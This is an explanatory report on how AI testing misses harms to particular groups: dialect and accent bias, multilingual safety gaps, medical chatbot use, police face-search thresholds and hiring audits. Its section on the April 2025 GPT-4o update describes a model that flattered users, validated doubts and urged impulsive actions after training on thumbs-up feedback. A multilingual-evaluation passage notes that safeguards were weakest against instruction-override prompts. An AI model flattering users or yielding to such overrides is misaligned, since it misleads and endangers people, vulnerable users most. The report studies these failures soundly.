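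The study had no native writers for comparison, so it can't show a gap between groups. One of its authors also works for the editing company. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) found a similar spread in error rates across detectors on human text in general. The commercial detector Pangram had an error rate near zero, while open-source detectors wrongly flagged up to 78% of human texts.

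### Dialects and accents

A language model can also treat people differently because of how they write, even when it interprets their meaning correctly. *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (Dalhousie News, 2026) describes how Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji tested this. They adapted a method that linguists developed in the 1960s, in which listeners rate a speaker who says the same thing in different accents. They wrote 260 groups of sentences, each group expressing one meaning in Standard American English, African American Vernacular English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. They measured how strongly ten language models associated each version with words such as "reliable" or "shady" when judging a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate.

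Abdullah and Orji found that models can associate different dialects with different stereotypes. Earlier research had compared only the two American varieties, so it couldn't separate the effect of race from that of a dialect's prestige. The two Nigerian varieties differ in prestige but not in nationality. Orji argues that the dialect must be the cause because the four versions have the same meaning, and this is right if they really match. However, associating a dialect with the word "shady" doesn't show that a model would reject an application, and the test did not involve real tenants.

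Some newer models process sound directly, without turning speech into text. They can respond to a speaker's accent even when they get every word right, which is a different problem from the transcription errors described earlier. Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025) reports that some companies already use AI to score candidates' interview answers.

In November, *Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026) reported on a University of Washington study in which people with different accents read the same script. Models from Google and OpenAI gave American and British speakers higher scores than Chinese and Nigerian speakers. The study covered interviews and tests. Part of such a difference might be legitimate in a pronunciation test, but it is much harder to justify in a job interview where everyone gives the same answer.

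The effect of a speaker's accent on the quality of replies seems to vary a lot between models. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) tested three speech models with the same words spoken in six accents and compared the quality of the replies. With LFM2-Audio, the average helpfulness rating was 0.59 points higher for speakers with a southern British accent than for those with an eastern European one. With Qwen3-Omni, the gap between the accents with the highest and lowest ratings was 0.14 points.

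In direct comparisons, replies to speakers with eastern European accents won only 31.6% of the time and lost overall to replies to speakers with every other accent. But the models were equally polite to everyone, and 88% of the comparisons for respectfulness were ties. A user who gets a courteous but less useful answer can't tell that someone else got a better one, and a tester who looks only for insults or condescension would also miss the difference.

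The effect also depends on the task. *VIBE* (2026) scored speech models on how much their answers changed with the speaker's accent. On one set of recordings, the average score was 8.25 when the models gave advice and 1.97 when they reviewed job candidates. A developer might test hiring first because of the legal risk and conclude that accent matters little. The recordings came from only 24 speakers, but the models ranked similarly on a second set with different accents (rank correlation 0.76).

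### Languages other than English

The language a person speaks may matter more than some of their other traits. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) tested nine speech models on multiple-choice questions and found them fairly robust to demographic factors such as the speaker's gender, but highly sensitive to the language and to the order of the answer options. The sensitivity to order suggests that, in any language, some of their correct answers depended on how the options were arranged.

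Safety behaviour also varies with language. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and much of that training and testing is in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how government AI safety institutes and related offices from eight countries and the European Union tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages in early 2025. The developer of one of these models officially supported it only in English.

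The institutes prepared about 700 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to override a model's instructions. Native speakers checked the translations, and human annotators judged whether each response was acceptable. In every language, the share of acceptable responses was within about 10 to 15% of the English result. Mandarin and Japanese also lagged behind English, so the problem was not confined to languages with little training data. Safeguards were weakest against attempts to override instructions and strongest on intellectual property.

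In several languages, including Malay, Telugu and Kiswahili, the models sometimes began with a warning and then gave part of the harmful content. A scoring program that looks for a warning could mark such a response as safe. The institutes also tried another language model as the judge, and concluded that people still need to check its decisions, especially when a response mixes safe and harmful elements.

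Vij and colleagues call their results indicative. They used one run per language and had few annotators for most languages. Some translations kept English names or references that made little sense locally, so a prompt might have been less realistic in Telugu than in English. Incoherent answers were more common in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili, and it is hard to say whether such answers count as safe.

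Both models are now old. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) lists only one later joint exercise by the institutes, from July 2025, on models that act as agents.

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024 that anyone can download. The model gave no unsafe responses to 75 harmful requests in English. It gave 35 unsafe responses to 375 requests in five other languages, or 9.3%. The rate ranged from 6.7% in Tagalog to 10.7% in Swahili and Bengali.

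Each language had only 75 requests, so the results for individual languages are imprecise. By the rule of three, the true English rate could be as high as 4%. The difference between English and Swahili is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.008), but the difference between English and Tagalog could be (p ≈ 0.06). A small language model labelled the responses, and it may be less accurate outside English.

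Researchers measured a similar gap in GPT-4 in 2023, so the paper describes this one as what remains after two more years of multilingual safety training. But comparing the two models can't show how much that training achieved, because GPT-4 was much larger and came from another company.

### People who don't know which facts matter

Most patients don't know which symptoms to mention, unlike the doctors who write medical test questions. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference this makes.

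Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 adults in the UK written scenarios about common medical problems, such as a sudden severe headache. Each participant had to choose a course of action on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three chatbots or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's.

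The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, with these results:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one afterwards | below 34.5% | below 34.5% | below 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
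| Participant chose the right course of action | below 44.2% | below 44.2% | below 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, so if a third of the chatbot users succeeded, about 47% of the control group did. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a course of action.

The first three rows show where the information was lost. On average, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the whole scenario, but only 69% of the time in conversation with participants. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16, the participant's first message left out important details. Only seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked.

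An even larger loss, of at least 34 percentage points, came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, only 34% of them correct, and participants had to decide which to believe. Of the conditions participants listed in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is little better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

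Small differences in wording could also change the model's advice. Two participants sent very similar messages describing symptoms of bleeding around the brain. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The group that the language models failed in this study was chosen to resemble the UK adult population. The default user in a medical exam question is a trained professional, which excludes almost everyone else. Breaking down the exam results by disease or by the patient's sex would not reveal this failure, because nobody in the test has to describe their own symptoms.

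Bean and colleagues checked whether an ordinary benchmark would have predicted the result. They selected 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a set based on medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded in the matching scenario.

The researchers also replaced the participants with language models told to act as patients, which is a cheap way to test conversations. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. In 26 of 30 combinations of scenario and model, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose the wrong one. Their success at naming conditions in a given scenario was unrelated to how well real people did.

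The study's participants were paid volunteers imagining an illness, without the fear that comes with real symptoms or the knowledge people have of their own bodies. The study used only ten scenarios, all about common conditions, and the conversations took place between August and October 2024. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but were unsure whether the improvement would carry over to real users.

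### Vulnerable users and long conversations

Another assumption is that an answer is equally safe for everyone who receives it. Advice on cutting calories may be sensible for most people but dangerous for someone recovering from an eating disorder, who might ask for it in the same words.

In *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare* (2025), Kempermann and colleagues had evaluators rate the safety of health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some evaluators saw only the question and the answer, while others also saw a description of the user. For highly vulnerable users, the same answers scored about 5 out of 7 (safe) without the description and about 3 (somewhat unsafe) with it.

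Users who explain their situation may still not get safer answers. When Kempermann and colleagues repeated the test with questions that included the details people said they would normally disclose, safety scores did not improve significantly. In another 2025 study, Wu and colleagues gave six models much fuller background on each user, and safety scores rose by 43%. The two results are compatible if people tend to leave out the facts that matter most, as many participants did in the medical study. A chatbot could ask for these facts, but each extra question would also collect sensitive information from users who are not at risk.

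People in acute crisis are a tiny share of users. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The company had reported more than 800 million weekly users that month, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people a week. It also estimated that 0.07%, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are hard to detect and that its estimates might change.

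A random sample of 10,000 users would include about 15 people with signs of suicidal planning, so harmful answers to all 15 would lower the chatbot's overall score by only 0.15 percentage points. By the rule of three, the chatbot would have to respond to about 300 such users without a failure to show that it fails fewer than 1% of them. Finding 300 by random sampling would take about 200,000 users. Developers therefore have to build separate tests for crises and decide in advance what a good answer is.

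Many safety tests also consist of one message and one reply, while a distressed person may talk to a chatbot for hours. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply to one in 1,000 messages from such a person, and the replies are independent. It would score 99.9% on a test of single messages, but over 200 messages the chance of at least one harmful reply is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%.

The risk can also grow during the conversation. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of a model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew longer. In its example, a model directs a user to a crisis line when they first mention suicide, but after many messages gives an answer that violates the company's rules. A test made only of opening messages would miss this later failure.

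### Where newer models do better

Developers can reply that many of these failures come from models they have since replaced, and there is good evidence for this on exam questions in other languages. OpenAI tests its models on a large multiple-choice exam that professional translators put into 14 languages. According to the company's figures from August 2025, the faster version of GPT-5 got about 88% right in Spanish and 66% in Yoruba, a language with tens of millions of speakers in West Africa. The version that reasons before answering got about 91% and 81%, which narrowed the gap from about 22 percentage points to 10. But each question states all the relevant facts, so the results don't show how well the models would answer a vague question from a Yoruba speaker.

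OpenAI has also reported progress in how its models respond to people in crisis. On a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an October 2025 update to GPT-5 followed the company's guidelines 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI also estimated that its newest models were more than 95% reliable in long conversations. The company wrote both the tests and the guidelines, and it chose cases where failure was likely, so these percentages don't give the failure rate in ordinary use.

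There is less evidence of progress for users who don't know what to mention. *MentalHospital* (2026) tested 12 language models in simulated psychiatric consultations. On objective measures of clinical skill, medical trainees scored an average of 27 percentage points higher than the strongest medical model, and experienced clinicians 37 points higher. The best models matched or beat the clinicians on expressed empathy, diagnostic rigour and choice of treatment, but they were worse at interviewing, which includes gathering the relevant facts efficiently. The patients were simulated, and Bean and colleagues' results suggest that real patients could be harder to interview.

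## How developers and operators miss or overrule warnings

A test result has no effect unless someone in the organisation has to act on it. Suppose an engineer at the company with the message sorter decides on her own initiative to break the score down by group, and finds 60% accuracy for second-language writers. The release rule covers only the overall score, which is high enough to pass. The product manager has promised clinics a launch date, and nobody is responsible for accuracy for second-language patients. She reports the figure, the manager says the team will look at it in the next version, and the program goes on sale without anyone having broken a rule.

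### How teams choose which groups to test

Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019) interviewed 35 people who worked on machine learning products and surveyed 267 for *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*. Teams often learned that a product was seriously failing a group of people only after release, from a customer's complaint or a news story, and found it hard to know where to look for such failures beforehand. One interviewee worked on software that names celebrities in pictures. Everyone on the team knew Beyoncé, but nobody knew what a particular Taiwanese celebrity looked like, so the interviewee could not have fixed the data if it had too few pictures of that celebrity.

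Complaints are a poor way to detect failures that mainly affect one group. In the test of 10,000 messages, the sorter made 285 mistakes on fluent writers' messages and 200 on second-language writers' messages. If one in ten fluent writers complains about a mistake and only one in fifty second-language writers does, the company gets about 28 complaints from the first group and four from the second. Second-language writers then account for only one in eight complaints, although their error rate is 13 times as high. Many patients would not complain because they don't know that a program decided they could wait.

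Teams that want to test by group face other obstacles. *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (Madaio, Egede and colleagues, 2022) reports on interviews and workshops with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies. The teams struggled to choose measures of performance, decide which groups mattered most and find data on them. They had little contact with the people their systems affected, and business priorities favoured customers over marginalised groups. The customer is often not the person the system judges. For example, clinics buy the message sorter, and a clinic with few second-language patients has little reason to pay for tests on them.

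Some companies employ specialists in AI ethics, but they can't necessarily stop a launch. Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed such specialists for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023). They found that launches took priority, that company targets rewarded what was easy to measure, and that frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships the specialists relied on. Specialists could also put their positions at risk by raising a problem.

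Interviews like these can't show how often companies ignore a warning, and people who agree to talk about fairness probably care about it more than most. Organisations' own records are the best sources for the details of a single decision.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains how this happened and lists other effects, including "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions."

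The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, software scores them, and the model shifts towards the kind of answer that scores well. For one of the changes, OpenAI added a score based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, and the company believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

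Before the update launched, automated tests of the model's behaviour and of skills such as mathematics and coding generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, although OpenAI also tested answers on subjects such as suicide. Staff who knew the company's guidelines well also talked to the model, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

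These testers did not name sycophancy as a problem, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for a while and had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model. The managers weighed good results against a few people's unease and chose to launch, which OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

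The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because one of its measures was thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of signal that had helped cause the problem. That measure therefore missed the same kinds of failure as the training, just as test messages from the same dozen clinics do. A person whose paranoid belief the model has just confirmed may well press thumbs-up. Even if such users had objected, there were too few of them to change the average noticeably.

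The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

The update could flatter anyone. A flattering chatbot annoys most people, but it is more dangerous for someone who is manic, delusional or about to do something reckless. OpenAI mentioned risks to mental health and wrote that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus. It published no figures on who was affected, so the view that the risks fell mainly on vulnerable users is an inference from the model's behavior.

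OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. This addresses the decision that went wrong, though the company must still judge how much unease among testers is enough to block a launch. Another change, an early trial for users who volunteer, will probably help less with this kind of failure, because people who sign up to try new software are unlikely to be the ones most at risk from it.

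### A precise warning about police face searches

OpenAI's testers had only a vague sense that something was wrong. British police chiefs had measurements.

Police officers can compare a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a security camera or a doorbell, with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. They run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The software gives each comparison a similarity score and returns a list of the best matches. Police can set a threshold so that the list includes only faces that score above it.

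The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested this software for the Home Office. Its report, the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), describes a test with 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, and about 180,000 real custody photographs. The custody photographs came in equal numbers from Asian, Black and white women and men. In 3,513 searches, the database contained another picture of the volunteer, and the laboratory counted how often the software found it. In another 3,914 it did not, so any face the software returned was a false positive. The results depended heavily on the threshold:

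| Threshold | True match found | False positives, everyone | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

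At a threshold of 0.80, the software found the right person 99% of the time and returned a false positive in fewer than 3% of searches overall. But the false positive rate was 0.04% for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects, and almost all the false positives among Black subjects were women. *Gender Shades* reported a similar pattern, but in this tool an error can make someone a suspect.

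The exact ratios between the groups' error rates are less reliable than the finding that the rates differ. The standard error of the false match rate for white volunteers is as large as the rate itself, as would happen if one of the 168 white volunteers had produced every false match. A claim that the software errs 100 times as often for Black women as for white women therefore depends on very few errors. The rate for Black women is better established, with a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 15%.

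A false positive puts the wrongly matched person in the database at risk, and that person usually belongs to the same group as the unknown person in the picture. Black women account for about 1% of the arrests in the figures the laboratory cites. If they also make up 1% of the 19 million custody photographs, the real database holds about 190,000 pictures of Black women, compared with 30,000 in the test. More pictures mean more chances of a close resemblance, so at the same threshold the real false positive rate for Black women could be higher than the measured one.

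### Raising the threshold and lowering it again

Wilding and Boffey, who obtained internal documents, report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. An earlier sign came in 2022, when the Home Office tested the search software it had updated the year before and found many more correct matches but also more false positives for women than for men.

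The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, responded by ordering a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the order the following month. According to its documents, the share of searches returning a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%, and the change had hurt "operational effectiveness".

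Those percentages count potential matches, true and false together. A fall of three quarters would be a serious loss only if most of the missing results were correct. In the laboratory's test, moving from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of the true matches. At that rate, nearly all the results that disappeared from real searches would have been false. Real searches probably lose a larger share of true matches, because the volunteers' photographs were sharp and well framed, while a blurred frame from a security camera can give even a true match a low score. The police could have checked a sample of the lost results against the outcomes of the investigations to see how many were true matches. Wilding and Boffey report no such check.

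Raising the threshold removes a gap between groups in false matches but creates one in missed matches. At 0.90, the software found the true match for 97.9% of Asian subjects, 91.3% of white subjects and 86.9% of Black subjects. The police therefore had a real trade-off to consider. But forces noticed when they lost leads and could complain, while a woman wrongly listed as a candidate usually never finds out.

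The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. But the Home Office's *Summary* says that at the police's operational setting, the software returned the true match in over 99% of searches where there was one to find. In the laboratory's table, only thresholds of about 0.80 and below reach 99%. If the *Summary*'s figure comes from the laboratory's test, police were using a setting at which at least about one in ten searches for Black women who were not in the database would return someone else.

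Outsiders had no chance to object at the time. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, learned of the problem only in late November 2025, about 14 months after the police chiefs. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called this disappointing because the office had been in regular contact with the Home Office and the police. At 25,000 searches a month, forces would have run about 350,000 in those 14 months.

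The police and crime commissioners, who oversee local forces, also complained that nobody had told the affected communities about the bias. The commissioners knew of no case in which it had harmed anyone, but said this was "more by luck than design", as The Guardian reported in *Home Office admits facial recognition tech issue with black and Asian subjects* (2025).

A police force can also act on a warning. Essex Police paused its use of live facial recognition, which scans passers-by, after finding possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). But live scanning is a separate tool from the national database, and the pause did not affect other forces, whereas the database's threshold applied to all of them.

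### The official defence and the outcome in 2026

The Home Office argues that the software makes no decisions. A trained operator looks at every list of candidates, and if the operator confirms a match, an investigating officer reviews it and must find other evidence before acting. The Home Office describes the results as intelligence rather than evidence. It adds that these safeguards predate the laboratory's findings, and that police have since reissued the training and guidance. According to the police chiefs' documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025. Supporters also point to the serious offenders the police have identified with the technology.

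The Home Office's other answer was to replace the software. The police were using a version from 2020, although the vendor, Cognitec, had since released several updates, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. A companion *Summary* from the Home Office (2025) explains that the replacement comes from another company, Idemia, and that the same laboratory tested it. In December 2025, the Home Office expected the new software to come into use during 2026, but in November 2026 its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) said that forces would be able to adopt it from 2027.

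Official descriptions of the replacement have also become less careful. The first said that police can use it "at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance". A spokesperson then said that it had no statistically significant bias, and the November 2026 announcement called it "without bias". The reference to settings matters most, because the old software also had such settings, at least for false positives. At a threshold of 0.85, the laboratory found the differences between groups too small to be statistically significant. Whoever sets the new software's threshold can reintroduce a gap by changing it, as the police chiefs did in 2024.

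The Home Office asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces use these searches, and the inspectorate published its findings on 11 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, reports that the bias remained. Some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence, and some made too few further enquiries. In a few cases, officers relied on a match so heavily that they took inappropriate action. Officers also searched with blurred pictures and pictures showing several faces. Ben Russell, who leads on facial recognition for the police chiefs, replied that the police were committed to using the technology ethically and proportionately.

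CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells face comparison software, says the inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74% of which returned at least one possible match. This is far above the 14% under the stricter threshold, which suggests that the police had not restored that threshold, although the count may include searches of other databases. The post also says the inspectors found that police do not always record their searches. The absence of reported wrongful arrests is therefore weak evidence that none occurred, because police can't trace a mistaken arrest to a search they never logged.

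Parliament's Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into police technology on 25 November 2026. The committee's *New inquiry* (2026) notes that earlier attempts to modernise the Police National Database failed to meet acceptable standards of time, cost and quality.

### Whether human reviewers catch the errors

The National Physical Laboratory tested only the software and did not test human review, the main safeguard in the Home Office's defence.

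Operator review can reduce the number of errors without distributing them more fairly. At a threshold of 0.80, the software returns a false match in 99 of every 1,000 searches for Black women who are not in the database, and in about one of every 1,000 for white women who are not. If operators rejected 90% of false matches regardless of race, about ten would remain for Black women and an average of 0.1 for white women, so the ratio would stay the same. To make the numbers equal, operators would have to reject almost all the false matches for Black women and a much smaller share of those for white women.

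A 90% rejection rate may also be optimistic, because the software selects the faces that look most like the suspect. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on candidate lists from a passport-screening system. Participants made errors on more than half of the lists for adults. Passport officers who used the system daily did no better than students, but highly trained specialists scored 20 percentage points higher. The value of the police safeguard therefore depends on whether the operators' training resembles the specialists'.

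Reviewers may also adopt the system's bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose between job candidates whose CVs were matched for quality but included names and memberships that indicated race. Without AI advice, or with advice that favoured no race, people selected candidates of each race at equal rates. When the simulated AI favoured one group, people chose that group's candidates up to 90% of the time. Some followed the recommendations even though they thought them poor or unimportant. Real recruiters might take more care because they are choosing their own future colleagues, but they would also have more CVs to read and less time for each.

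Biased models can mislead doctors too. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested how well 457 American clinicians could identify the cause of sudden breathing failure from patient descriptions. Unaided, they were right 73.0% of the time. Advice from an ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. Advice from a deliberately biased model, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, lowered it by 11.3 points.

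Some of the clinicians also saw which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the model. These areas had nothing to do with the diagnosis, which should have exposed the bias. The clinicians' accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference from the group without explanations was not statistically significant. The cases were online descriptions, whereas a doctor at the bedside can examine the patient and order more tests. But in the hospital scheme that used predicted costs, the doctors were dealing with their own patients and also corrected little of the bias.

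The form of a model's advice can affect whether its bias carries over into people's decisions. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 people without clinical training read summaries of calls about someone in a mental health crisis and decided whether to send medical help or the police. Their unaided decisions showed no racial or religious bias. When a biased model recommended what to do, both groups called the police more often for African American and Muslim men. When the same model only flagged a risk of violence, without recommending a response, their decisions stayed unbiased.

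A reviewer can widen a gap between groups even when the software treats them equally. Groh and colleagues (2024) asked several hundred dermatologists and several hundred general doctors to diagnose skin diseases from photographs, with and without advice from a model that was about equally accurate on light and dark skin. The advice improved the accuracy of both kinds of doctor by more than a third. But the general doctors improved more on light skin than on dark skin, which widened the gap in their accuracy between skin tones.

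## What regulators and required audits catch

An outside body can step in before a system goes on sale, at intervals while it is in use, or after it has harmed someone. If the company needed permission to sell its message sorter, a regulator would see the 95.2% and whatever breakdowns the company sent. An auditor a year later would see which patients the program had flagged in real clinics, but probably not which unflagged patients had needed a call. A lawyer for a patient nobody called would start with only that patient's message and might need a court order to see others.

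### Clearing AI medical devices

In the United States, the FDA decides whether AI medical devices, such as programs that read scans, can be sold. Nearly all of them go through a route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, often without a new trial on patients. If the older device's maker never had to report results for each group of patients, the comparison doesn't require the new device's maker to do so either.

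FDA reviewers see the manufacturer's full application, but hospitals and patients see only a short public summary. In 2025, Windecker and colleagues examined the summaries of 903 AI devices and found that 505 described a study of clinical performance. Of those 505, 145 (16% of all the devices) gave data by sex and 117 (13%) addressed age groups. In 2024, Muralidharan and colleagues found that only 3.6% of 692 summaries stated the race or ethnicity of the people in the tests, and even those summaries may not have given separate results for each group.

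A manufacturer may have sent the FDA subgroup results that the public summary leaves out, but a hospital can't use those results to choose between two products. In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance that asks makers of AI devices for subgroup results, but this kind of guidance is only a recommendation, even when final.

Lee and colleagues (2025) matched 950 cleared AI devices to recall records and found 182 recalls affecting 60 of the devices. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance. Most of the recalled devices had reached the market without a clinical trial, and the researchers linked the early recalls to this lack of clinical validation. But publicly traded companies made about half of the devices and accounted for more than 90% of the recalls, so sales volume or investor pressure may also matter.

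Recalls are also a poor way to find failures that affect particular groups. Manufacturers usually recall a device because it malfunctions, but a program that misses more disease in one group may be working as designed.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, applies to employers that use an "automated employment decision tool". They must hire an independent auditor every year to check the tool for bias, post a summary of the results on their website, and tell candidates that they use the tool (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026).

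Under Local Law 144, the auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The law doesn't require figures for age or disability, and it sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.5 complies by publishing that number, although the employer may be breaking other laws against discrimination.

If a tool gives scores, the auditor counts how many people in each group scored above the overall median. But few employers interview half their applicants, and a tool that passes at the median can fail at a stricter cut-off. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply, their scores follow bell curves of equal width, and group A's average is a quarter of a standard deviation higher. About 550 people from group A and 450 from group B score above the median, so the impact ratio is 0.82. If the employer interviews only the top 200, about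 122 come from group A and 78 from group B, and the ratio falls to 0.64.

In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues analysed all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. The rules let an auditor pool records from several employers and different jobs, the kind of pooling that made the pymetrics models look acceptable. An employer can therefore post an audit that contains little or none of its own data, and readers often can't tell. The researchers could not identify the job in 62% of the audits. The audits that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted for one vendor's tools seemed to include results from the same underlying analyses.

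An auditor who lacks enough real records may use "test data" instead, and 16% of the audit reports relied on it. In one case, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. Random scores will show roughly equal treatment of every group, however the real tool treats them.

53% of the audits included at least one impact ratio below 0.8, always in a breakdown by race or by race and sex together. This is consistent with an earlier study's finding that 96% of individual ratios were above 0.8. An audit can easily contain 20 ratios, and if each independently has a 4% chance of being low, the audit has a 56% chance of containing at least one low ratio. Some of the low ratios may therefore reflect small groups and chance. Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, so many audits include no ratio for Native American or Pacific Islander applicants.

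Missing answers add more uncertainty. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and the calculation leaves these people out. To see how much they could matter, Gerchick and colleagues worked out the lowest and highest selection rate each group could have had:

selected / (applied + unknown) ≤ group's true rate ≤ (selected + unknown) / (applied + unknown)

Suppose a tool selects 90 of 200 Black applicants, or 45%, and the most-selected group's rate is 50%, giving an impact ratio of 0.90. Another 60 applicants didn't state their race. If they were all Black, the true ratio would be 0.69 if the tool rejected all of them and 1.15 if it selected all of them. On this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That share would be 28% if the unknown applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others.

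### How many employers comply

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audits and notices from 391 employers, as a job seeker might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Consumer Reports, which helped run the study, concludes in *New Research* that job seekers can't be expected to find or use these documents.

The study doesn't establish that the 95% of employers that posted no audit were breaking the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion, so two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit. An employer that posts nothing may use no such software, may have decided that its recruiters have enough influence to exempt it, or may be hiding a bad result. The public can't tell which, a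 situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, describes the 18 employers as 5% of those the law covers, but nobody knows how many of the 391 it covers.

The law also gives employers a reason not to publish their audits. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, and a published audit with a low impact ratio could support a discrimination lawsuit that costs more. Published audits may therefore show better results than unpublished ones.

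### The State Comptroller's findings

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement and called the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper.

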